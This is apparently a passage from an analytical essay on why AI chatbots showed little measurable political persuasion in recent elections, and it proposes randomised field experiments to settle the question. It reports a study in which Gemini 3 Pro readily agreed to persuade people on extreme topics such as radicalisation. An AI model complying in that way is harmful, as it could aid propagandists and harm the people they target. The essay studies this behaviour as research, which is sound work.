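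A second explanation is that the effects exist but are too small to see. An average shift of 0.22 points would be lost in the noise of any election, even if no rival chatbot cancelled it out. This is a sound reply to Tadepalli's view that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the world, because the midterms could rule out only large effects. The UK AI Security Institute takes the more careful position that real-world impacts remain uncertain. But the explanation also supports much of the sceptics' case, since effects too small to detect are less alarming than the "very strange outcomes" that Altman expected.

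Third, developers' restraint may limit how much models influence people. OpenAI restricts the use of its products for political campaigning, and models sometimes refuse harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without having to be tricked into ignoring its safeguards.

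A determined propagandist needs only one permissive frontier model, so suppliers' restrictions probably explain little of the absence of malicious persuasion. They may have more effect on law-abiding campaigns, which risk losing access if they break a supplier's rules. But Kowal and colleagues measured only whether models would try to persuade, and a model that agrees to write extremist propaganda may still write it badly.

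Finally, experiments may underestimate what AI can do. Researchers cannot let a model lie freely, impersonate a friend or spend a year winning somebody's trust. GPT-4o ranked higher on Reddit than in OpenAI's test, which Linch sees as a sign of this, though the two results are hard to compare.

If experiments underestimate AI, Tadepalli's question becomes harder to answer, since an even better persuader should have had more visible effects. The most plausible answer combines Simon's view with the evidence from the contests. AI persuades well once a conversation has started, but the people who have tried to use it for politics have mostly failed to start one.

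### Evidence that would settle the question

Election results cannot show whether a chatbot failed to persuade voters or hardly anybody talked to it. A campaign could find out by sending everyone the same opening text and randomly assigning those who reply to an AI persuader, a trained canvasser or a chat about something neutral, such as where to vote. Everyone in the three groups would have chosen to reply, so any difference between the groups' later opinions would come from the conversation. An independent firm could survey them a few weeks later without mentioning the campaign.

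If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in earlier calculations, this design needs about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. Randomising before the first text would require about 130,000 people per group to detect the average effect of 0.22 points. At a response rate of 1.7%, getting replies from 2,100 people takes about 124,000 texts. If only one in ten of those who reply answers the survey, getting 2,100 survey responses takes 1.2 million texts, about half the number Vector Political had already sent that year.

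If the AI moved these voters by 10 points and the canvassers moved them by 6, AI's ability would have carried over from the experiments, and its influence on elections would be small because it reached few people. Better ways of starting conversations, perhaps by agents, could then increase that influence quickly. If the voters hardly moved, even after long conversations, the effects in experiments would depend on participants being paid to pay attention or having weakly held views, and sending more texts would not help. If AI and canvassers did equally well, that would mean AI loses its lead over professionals when people type on their phones between other tasks.

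Campaigns could also measure behaviour. American states keep public records of who voted, though not how they voted, so researchers could check whether a chatbot raised turnout without relying on anyone's memory or honesty.

Shops may provide the clearest evidence, because they have both the attention and the records that campaigns lack. A retailer could have its AI assistant promote certain products to a random half of its customers, then compare how many of those products the two halves buy and return. If promoted products sold much better and customers kept them, the results with e-books would extend to ordinary purchases. If returns rose nearly as much as sales, the assistant would be much better at closing sales than at changing what people want.
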